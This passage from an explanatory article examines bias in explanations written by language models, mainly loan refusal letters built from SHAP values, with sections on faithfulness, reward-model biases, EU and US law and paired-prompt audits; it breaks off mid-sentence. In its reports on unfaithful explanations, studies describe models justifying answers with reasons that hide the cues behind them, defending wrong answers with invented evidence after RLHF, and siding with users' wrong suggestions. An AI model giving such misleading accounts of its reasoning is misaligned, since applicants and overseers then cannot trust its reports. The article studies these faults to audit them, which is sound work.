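# Bias in explanations written by language models, and how to audit for it

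## What a generated explanation is and how it can be biased

A generated explanation is a text in which a language model gives reasons for a decision, a prediction or an answer. A bank may send one to an applicant it has turned down, and a chatbot may attach one to its own answer. The explanation is biased if it systematically skews what readers believe about those reasons, even if the decision itself is sound.

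### Two kinds of generated explanation

A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes several forms. The model may write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought), list the input words that mattered most, or state what change would have altered the answer. For example, after classifying the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, a model might name "boring" as the decisive word, or say that replacing it with "great" would have made the classification positive.

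An explanation narrative starts with a decision made by another system, which in lending is often a statistical model trained on past loans. A technical method works out how much each input affected the decision, and a language model turns the numbers into prose. Researchers call this prose an XAI (explainable AI) narrative.

Readers can check an explanation narrative against the numbers behind it, but a self-explanation has no such numbers to check against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

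In an intermediate case, a language model receives another system's decision but no technical output, and has to guess the reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this on credit risk models. The importance rankings that the language models inferred generally agreed poorly with those computed from the credit models. A letter based on such a guess can look exactly like an explanation narrative.

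### SHAP values and one refused loan

The technical method behind most explanation narratives is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is a number stating how far one input feature pushed a prediction up or down for one case. The calculation starts from the prediction the model would make knowing nothing about the applicant, and divides the distance from there to the actual prediction among the features:

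$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for this applicant, $\phi_0$ is the starting value, and the other terms are the SHAP values of the $M$ features.

The difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on what the model already knows. Take an invented model with two inputs. It puts the risk of default at 0.40 with no information, 0.56 with the length of the loan alone, 0.50 with the account balance alone, and 0.70 with both. Loan length adds 0.16 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.18. The balance adds 0.10 or 0.14, which averages to 0.12. The sum of 0.40, 0.18 and 0.12 is 0.70, as it should be. With more features the average runs over every possible order:

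$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the values add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change in the model makes that feature contribute more.

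Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give a complete example from a set of German loan applications from the 1970s. Their credit model gave one applicant a 70 percent probability of being a bad risk, above the 25 percent threshold for refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote the letter. The table pairs the three most important features with sentences from it. The feature values, signs and order come from the real case, but the sizes of the SHAP values are illustrative. A plus sign means the feature pushed the prediction towards "bad risk".

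| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value (illustrative) | Sentence in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 48 months | +0.14 | "Longer loan durations significantly increase the perceived risk of default" |
| Checking account | 0–200 Deutsche Mark | +0.07 | "A low checking account balance signals limited financial cushion" |
| Credit history | "critical/other credits" | −0.04 | "your credit history actually worked in your favor" |

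Added to a starting value of 0.45 and a combined +0.08 from the remaining features, these numbers give the 0.70 that led to refusal. The minus sign in the last row is correct. The "critical" label lowered the estimated risk in this model, and more than 40 percent of approved borrowers in the data had the same label.

The first two sentences in the table contain something that SHAP did not supply. A SHAP value gives the size and direction of a feature's contribution to the prediction, but not the reason a long loan should be risky. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) call such additions assumptions, meaning general knowledge that nobody can check against the SHAP table, and they deliberately asked for them. The prompt rules in Cedro and Martens (2026), *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, also ask for them by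 requiring a beginning, middle and end and an explicit account of cause and effect. A sample dialogue in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses a plainer style, telling the applicant that a credit score of 580 contributed −0.35 to the decision. This adds little that a reader could dispute, but few applicants would know what to do with it.

SHAP values also describe the model and may mislead readers about the world. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model in which an applicant's earlier defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen features by SHAP value. They still influenced the outcome, because they fed into the loan's risk grade, which ranked second. A letter based on these SHAP values would match the model but leave out the defaults, giving the applicant a poor idea of what had gone wrong.

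### Why organisations use narratives

A rejected applicant cannot do much with a number like +0.135. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role, and the EU's data protection rules call for plain language. Experts have long written such explanations by hand, and language models make it possible to produce one for every applicant.

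The evidence most often cited in favour of generated narratives comes from *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed readers of narratives written by GPT-4. In one survey, 66 lay respondents found the narratives convincing in 93.2 percent of cases. They saw no SHAP output, so this figure measures approval of the narratives but not preference for them over SHAP. In a separate survey, 68 lay respondents acted as bank employees and worked with both narratives and SHAP plots. Of these, 79.0 percent preferred the narratives for ease and 85.3 percent preferred them as something they would use.

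They also understood more with a narrative. With one, 83.8 percent picked the right one-sentence summary of why an applicant got a good or poor assessment, compared with 33.8 percent with a plot. When asked how a change in two features would affect the model's decision, 64.7 percent answered correctly with a narrative and 48.5 percent with a plot. There was no significant difference on a third question, and the respondents' own credit decisions agreed with the model's equally often in both formats. Data scientists were less enthusiastic about using the narratives themselves, though 83.3 percent said they would probably use them for a general audience. Five objected that the texts went further than the evidence, and one of them wrote that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

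Better comprehension does not always lead to better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people made predictions with the help of GPT-4o, which in most conditions also explained its own predictions. The explanations made people follow GPT-4o's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy.

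### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the decision, while its plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader. The two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for distinguishing them and for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Suppose the applicant with the 48-month loan had instead been told, "We refused your application because your credit history shows serious problems." This explanation is plausible because it is short and sounds like something a bank would write. But it is not faithful to this decision, since the credit history lowered the estimated risk, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

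Real models make this mistake. Van den Bulck and colleagues call it a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, never correctly described the "critical" credit history or two other favourable values that sound unfavourable. The narrative that Pratama and Tseng examined was worse. It described the applicant's age, income and business plans as raising the estimated risk, when all three had lowered it, and left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. That was a single case with a model of only 2.7 billion parameters. Stronger models do much better. Across four datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6 percent of the features scored, against 71.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

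A narrative can get other things wrong besides direction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, show a narrative about a student that also misstates a value and swaps the order of two features. Such errors are hard to notice. In the sample loan narrative printed by Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the table above it lists the housing as rented.

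Asking readers whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers usually compare an explanation narrative with the SHAP table instead, which assumes that the table is faithful to the model. They have to test self-explanations indirectly, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help predict how a model will behave and carry information that its inputs and outputs alone do not reveal, although some were highly misleading.

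Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds the property of utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader achieve a goal. A refused applicant's goal is usually to be accepted next time.

### Four faults

The same loan refusal can illustrate the four faults that an audit looks for. Unnecessary length looks the mildest, as in "Your loan would run for 48 months, which is a long time, and this long duration mattered because of its length." Nothing in that sentence is untrue, but padding can make one reason look like several or hide the reason that decided the case. If the letter has a word limit, padding also takes space from information the applicant could use.

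A shorter explanation is better only if the reader loses nothing by the cut. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing failed on two independent grounds, because its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation gave only the assets. A family that acted on it would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again. The paper tested 20 models on requests with several grounds for refusal. In 37 percent of the explanations that gave at least one ground in full, no change to what they cited would have reversed the decision.

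Inconsistency means that an explanation contradicts the decision, itself, or another explanation of the same case. For example, a letter might say, "Your credit history helped your application, which we refused because of your credit history." A stray contradiction is an ordinary error, but such errors become a bias when they lean one way, as they did in the models tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues. There, 86 percent of the statements that got a feature's direction wrong turned a point in the applicant's favour into a reason for refusal. A reader of many such letters would think the refusals better supported than they were.

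Overconfident wording biases an explanation by making a claim stronger than the evidence supports. For example, "You would certainly have defaulted on this loan" presents an estimated 70 percent chance of default as a certainty. An applicant who believes it may see no point in contesting the decision.

Unequal or slanted treatment usually goes unnoticed until someone compares letters. For example, a 50-year-old might read "A shorter loan would improve your chances", while a 25-year-old with the same finances reads "Young borrowers often struggle with debt." Each sentence might seem acceptable on its own, but the younger applicant has received a stereotype instead of advice. Van den Bulck and colleagues found differences between social groups in all four of their datasets. A letter can also be slanted towards one side, for example by describing the bank's caution as sensible and the applicant's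 request as irresponsible.

None of these faults requires a biased decision. A lender could apply one fair rule to everybody and still send colder or less accurate letters to some of them. The reverse is also possible and harder to detect. A lender that refused people because of their race could send them all the same courteous letter about the length of the loan. US law tries to prevent this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts that creditors must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and that if they use a scoring system, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". The requirement is partly meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, which works only if the explanations are faithful.

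## Why training produces long, confident and stereotyped explanations

A chatbot learns to explain things in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then show it examples of good answers. Finally, they use preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to push the model towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Pre-training and preference training can both affect how the model explains things, and so can asking it to give reasons for a decision that somebody has already made. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing one part of the process and measuring the result, but other causes remain conjecture.

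### Habits from human explanations

People rarely give every cause when they explain something. Asked why eating less beef helps the climate, many would mention methane from cattle but not deforestation. People also use examples, such as cutting up a pizza to show that 12 divided by 4 is 3. They often want to persuade as well as inform.

In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) expected language models to pick up such habits from their training text. They examined GPT-4's answers to instructions from Alpaca, a dataset generated by a language model. They kept 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation and set aside 500 that did not, such as requests for poems or simple facts. Three raters then answered yes-or-no questions about each answer.

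At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the 200 answers. In the paper's table, 79 of these were selective, meaning that they named some contributing factors, 86 contained illustrations, one was subjective and none was misleading. The paper's running text gives different counts (61, 58, 8 and 1), but the pattern is the same. GPT-4 also explained some things that people would have left unexplained. Two or more raters found explanations in 36 of the 53 answers on mathematics and programming, but two or more would have given a friend an explanation in only 23 cases.

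This resemblance does not prove that the habits came from pre-training. GPT-4 had already gone through later training, and Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test the effect of changing the training text. They suggest that later training against bias made subjective explanations rare. They also suspect that the instructions were too easy for GPT-4 to produce many wrong answers, so it rarely had one to defend.

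### How associations with groups enter

Stereotypes can enter through the same text. Pre-training adjusts a model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each word $w_t$ given the words before it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose the word "reckless" follows "young borrower" 6 times in 1,000 and "middle-aged borrower" 2 times in 1,000. The model that predicts this text best will give "reckless" three times the probability after "young borrower" as after "middle-aged borrower". The loss has no term for whether young borrowers are more reckless or people only write about them that way. Names and neighbourhoods can carry similar associations even when the text doesn't mention a group.

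These associations can enter explanations because SHAP values don't include reasons. A model asked to explain why an applicant's age raised the estimated risk will draw on common claims about people of that age in its training text.

The evidence for this route is indirect. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite work by Lin and colleagues showing that models repeat common human misconceptions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Christian and colleagues in which reward models, the scoring models used in preference training, inherited values from the pre-trained models they were built on. Both findings suggest that attitudes in the training text can survive later training, but neither shows that a particular stereotype in a loan letter came from a particular pattern in that text. To test that, researchers would have to alter the text, train again and compare the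 letters.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Preference training starts with a rater who sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score $R$. They fit the scores so that the difference between them predicts the rater's choice:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}$$

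They then train the language model to write answers with high scores, while a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps it close to its starting point. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

This last step can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ only in length, and raters choose the longer one 55.7 percent of the time. The difference in score is then $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the odds of the longer answer rise about 300-fold, so the model would write it more than 99 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.12$, it would do so about 87 percent of the time. This calculation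 is a simplification, because real training stops short of the ideal and real answers differ in many ways at once.

The first formula also suggests why preference training may not correct unequal treatment. Raters compare two letters to the same young applicant, never with the letter an older applicant would get. They may reject an open insult, but if every candidate letter is slightly colder than the older applicant's would be, their comparisons don't train the model to correct the difference. This argument is based on how the method works, not on an experimental result.

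### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report the figures of 55.7 percent and 0.04 in *A Long Way to Go*, where they followed length through the whole process. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model was instructed to make more or less helpful. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

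| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before preference training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT dataset, raters only slightly favoured longer answers, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues examined the training and found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. When the models confidently preferred one answer, it was usually the longer one, both when they agreed with the raters and when they didn't.

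Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, the resulting model beat the version from before this training in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for a model trained on the learned reward. However, language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves.

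In the other experiment, they removed preference pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this took the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The language model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before preference training, and the judges liked them better. This is good evidence that the preference data caused the length. But on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, where guessing would score 50.

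Newer reward models complicate this account. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, and four recent ones at or near the top of a public ranking. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a language model wrote a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). The second and third columns of the table show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a broader set of prompts and answers.

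| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Correlation with length, RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa showed the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance until the correct solution was longer than the wrong one. The other four models more often preferred a short wrong solution when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who had chosen training data to remove the preference for length. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the models. The wordy versions of the correct solutions may also have deserved lower scores because they contained clutter or new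 mistakes.

The last column pools answers to different prompts, so the rise in reward with length in all five models doesn't necessarily contradict this. A prompt that calls for a long answer may also tend to receive good ones. Preference training depends on how scores vary among answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation between length and reward had an average absolute value of only 0.10 across the five models, and it was positive for some models and negative for others. Lamparth and colleagues report −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and +0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.72 on WebGPT with the same kind of comparison.

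So the idea that models write long answers because raters prefer them fits the systems of 2023 much better than the newer reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as its reward model. Its answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, though a cap of 256 tokens limited how far they could grow. An auditor who finds padded letters today cannot assume that raters' preference for length caused the padding, and should also check for missing content, because a reward model that marks down long answers could favour a refusal letter that leaves out one of two grounds.

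### Hedges and confidence

The evidence on hedges is more consistent, at least for the scores. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I think", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95 and 2.72 percent respectively. The raters were therefore biased against expressions of uncertainty, but not in favour of strengtheners.

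A reward model trained on these datasets, the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later tested, exaggerated the pattern. Zhou and colleagues had it score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one, so dropping a hedge is enough to make an answer sound surer.

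Newer reward models also penalise hedges. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers from four sets of questions. On average, five reward models then scored the correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low, and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the other four.

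An ideal reward model would not penalise hedging when the answer is doubtful. But when the four newer models ranked a wrong answer to a mathematics question first, they still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99 percent of the time. On a set of general knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher in only 23.5 percent of such cases.

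*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias towards high stated confidence scores in every reward model it tested, though the bias was much stronger in some than in others. Some developers also penalise hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, does this to stop models from getting better scores from the judge by hedging everything. It sets an allowance of uncertain phrases based on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61 percent of its original value.

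It is less clear that these scores make language models overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found that models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF, and more strengtheners than hedges after it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also reports overconfidence in models after RLHF. But released versions of a model can differ in other ways, so a comparison like Zhou and colleagues' cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

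Lamparth and colleagues tested this more directly and got a different result. They trained a language model with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, which has a hedge penalty of 27.1 points. After 600 training steps, the language model's average stated confidence on trivia questions was 0.80, compared with 0.81 before. The training run was short, and stated confidence is not the same as confident wording, but the result shows that a language model does not necessarily pick up its reward model's bias.

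Stated confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, and stated confidence went from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Only the penalty differed between the runs, so it must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that models add hedges and qualifications when they are unsure, and that pressure to be brief removes them. They did not count hedges, so this explanation is conjecture. An organisation that asks for shorter letters should check whether the wording has also become more certain.

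### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases inside the reward models, without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, from which it calculates the score. To find the part of the list that represents hedging, they averaged the lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

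$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. This reduced the average hedge penalty in each of the five models to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1 percent. The corrected models still tended to favour plain wording when they had ranked the correct answer first, but far less strongly than before.

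The same method reduced the length bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, which suggests that its earlier accuracy had come from length alone. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

Other corrections were less reliable. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label matched its accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it also removed useful information. A bias towards answers in certain positions in a list shrank in only some models.

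On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time. Attempts to correct this bias failed because they also made the models agree less with right suggestions, or caused other problems. The bias could lead a language model to give two people with different opinions different reasons for the same answer. The reward models also scored text slightly higher or lower when it resembled the style of particular language models.

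Fein and colleagues used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, which raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. This shows that the correction can improve selection slightly. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the result does not show that the correction would change how a model writes.

### Explaining a decision already made

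Asking a model to justify a fixed decision presupposes that good reasons exist, which is a problem even if the model has no tendency toward long or confident answers. In human writing, a reason almost always follows the words "We refused your application because", so a model that has learned to continue such text will supply one.

Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a model for the sum of 1/7, 1/17 and 0.54, and it answered 0.8117. The correct answer is about 0.7417. When they asked for an explanation, the model wrote that the two fractions came to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 made 0.8117. The fractions actually come to about 0.2017, and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is 1.2517. The explanation looks like a calculation, but its steps do not lead to the model's answer.

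Kunz and Kuhlmann describe experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. The models gave other reasons instead, as we would expect if they were justifying conclusions they had reached in another way.

Preference training can make such justifications more convincing, because raters who cannot check an explanation reward it for being plausible. Lamparth and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Human approval rose, but the answers were barely more correct.

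This may help explain why most of the direction errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found counted against the applicant. A model that has to justify a refusal would make that kind of mistake, but so would a model that had learned from its training text that a "critical" credit history is bad. An auditor could separate the two causes by giving the model the same features and telling it that the bank had approved the loan. If the model then described the "critical" history as a strength, the decision would be causing the error. If it still called the history a weakness, associations learned in pre-training would be the more likely cause.

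## Setting a standard and designing the comparison

An auditor has to decide what counts as a fair explanation before comparing letters. "Neutral" can mean that everyone gets the same text, that everyone gets an explanation of equal quality, or that explanations differ only where the relevant facts differ. Political neutrality is a separate matter, which US federal rules on AI address separately. The law sets minimum requirements for an explanation but doesn't specify which meaning to use. The auditor also needs a way to tell bias from chance, because a language model rarely writes the same letter twice from the same input.

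### Three meanings of neutral

Suppose a bank refuses two applicants. Maria is still learning the language the bank writes in. She asked for a 48-month loan, and the bank refused her mainly because of the loan's length. Peter applied in his native language and asked for a shorter loan, but he already owes money to three other lenders.

If neutral means the same text, the bank needs a letter vague enough to fit both applicants, such as "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." If letters may differ only where the relevant facts differ, Maria's should give the length of the loan as the reason and Peter's should give his debts, with the same tone, vocabulary and amount of advice. If neutral means equal quality, Maria should be able to understand and use her letter as well as Peter can use his, so hers needs plainer wording. The relevant-facts standard rules out that change because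 her language skills played no part in the refusal.

Each standard has a weakness. Requiring the same text encourages vagueness. Requiring equal quality allows letters that are equally bad, so that standard also needs a minimum. The relevant-facts standard depends on who decides what is relevant, and a bank that counted reading ability as relevant could justify the plainer letter.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equal-quality standard. It argues that an organisation could comply formally by giving everyone an explanation, even if some groups received worse ones. It draws on Wachter and colleagues' distinction between formal compliance and substantive compliance, which requires an explanation the person can act on.

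The relevant-facts standard is the most practical for a controlled test. If two imaginary applicants have the same finances and receive the same decision, their letters should differ only by chance. The auditor can then use equal quality to judge whether a difference matters. If one letter says "repayments" and the other says "instalments", the text differs but the quality hardly does. If only one letter includes advice, the letters differ in both text and quality.

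### What the law requires

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can use this right if they consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes, it affects people's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity.

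The date this right takes effect is confusing. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, like other recent papers, gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement of the high-risk rules. That was the original plan, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will follow the later date in practice.

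Some applicants may have to wait even longer. If a high-risk system is in use before the December 2027 date, the amended Act applies to its operators only once they significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* also bases its case on Article 13, which it describes as requiring explanations that let people understand and contest decisions. But the wording quoted in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) requires systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is the organisation using the system, here the bank. An applicant's own right to an explanation comes from Article 86.

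The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and the courts have said more about what it requires. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too low. The credit agency gave her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in it. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and the dispute over what the agency had to add reached the Court of Justice.

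The ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires a company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The company may also need to say how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

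The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful. A letter that presented a favourable credit history as a reason for refusal would be hard to reconcile with them. Padding is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that information be concise.

The GDPR duty in this case applies to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 has no such limit, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably matter most when a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

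In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can wait until an applicant asks for the reasons if it has told the applicant of that right. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A narrative that explains why long loans are risky therefore goes beyond what Regulation B requires and adds another claim that could be wrong.

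None of these rules on explanations requires a comparison between groups. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, but this was to let the customer check the accuracy of what the agency told her, not to look for discrimination.

An applicant who received a worse letter because of her sex or race would have to rely on discrimination law instead. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which could plausibly include the explanation. EU directives ban discrimination by race or sex in the supply of services. But the applicant would first have to know that other people's letters were better. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to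 detect discrimination. A single letter can reveal an insult or a forbidden reason, but it can't show that someone else received more helpful advice.

Organisations can make that comparison, but the AI Act's new rule on bias testing does not require them to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out. The rule, Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, permits them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor can avoid needing such data by using invented applicants.

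### Paired prompts and placebo pairs

An auditor can test whether a model writes differently to men and women by using paired prompts, which are identical except for the detail under test. The auditor gives the model the same credit decision and the same SHAP table twice, once for an applicant called Thomas and once for an applicant called Anna. Because the decision and the reasons for it are fixed, any consistent difference between the letters must come from how the language model responds to the names. An auditor can also disclose, withhold or swap the applicant's sex.

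Some attributes are harder to change because the credit model uses them as inputs. Many credit models use age, for example, so a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same finances may have different SHAP values. If the auditor changes the age in the prompt but keeps the old table of SHAP values, the prompt will describe a case that the credit model might never produce. The auditor can avoid this by using a credit model that ignores age and stating the applicant's age outside the table.

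A difference between Anna's letter and Thomas's proves little by itself. Any change to a prompt can alter the output, and a name may suggest a person's age, class or region as well as their sex. The auditor therefore needs placebo pairs, such as Thomas and Martin or Anna and Julia, whose difference should not matter. The differences within these pairs give the noise floor, which is how much letters vary when the applicant's sex stays the same. The auditor should also use many names from each group, because a test with only Anna and Thomas cannot separate the effect of sex from the effect of anything else about those two names.

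Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt measure a smaller kind of noise. They show how much the letters vary by chance, but not how much they vary from one name to another. If the auditor averages $k$ runs of each prompt, the variance of that average (the square of its standard deviation) is:

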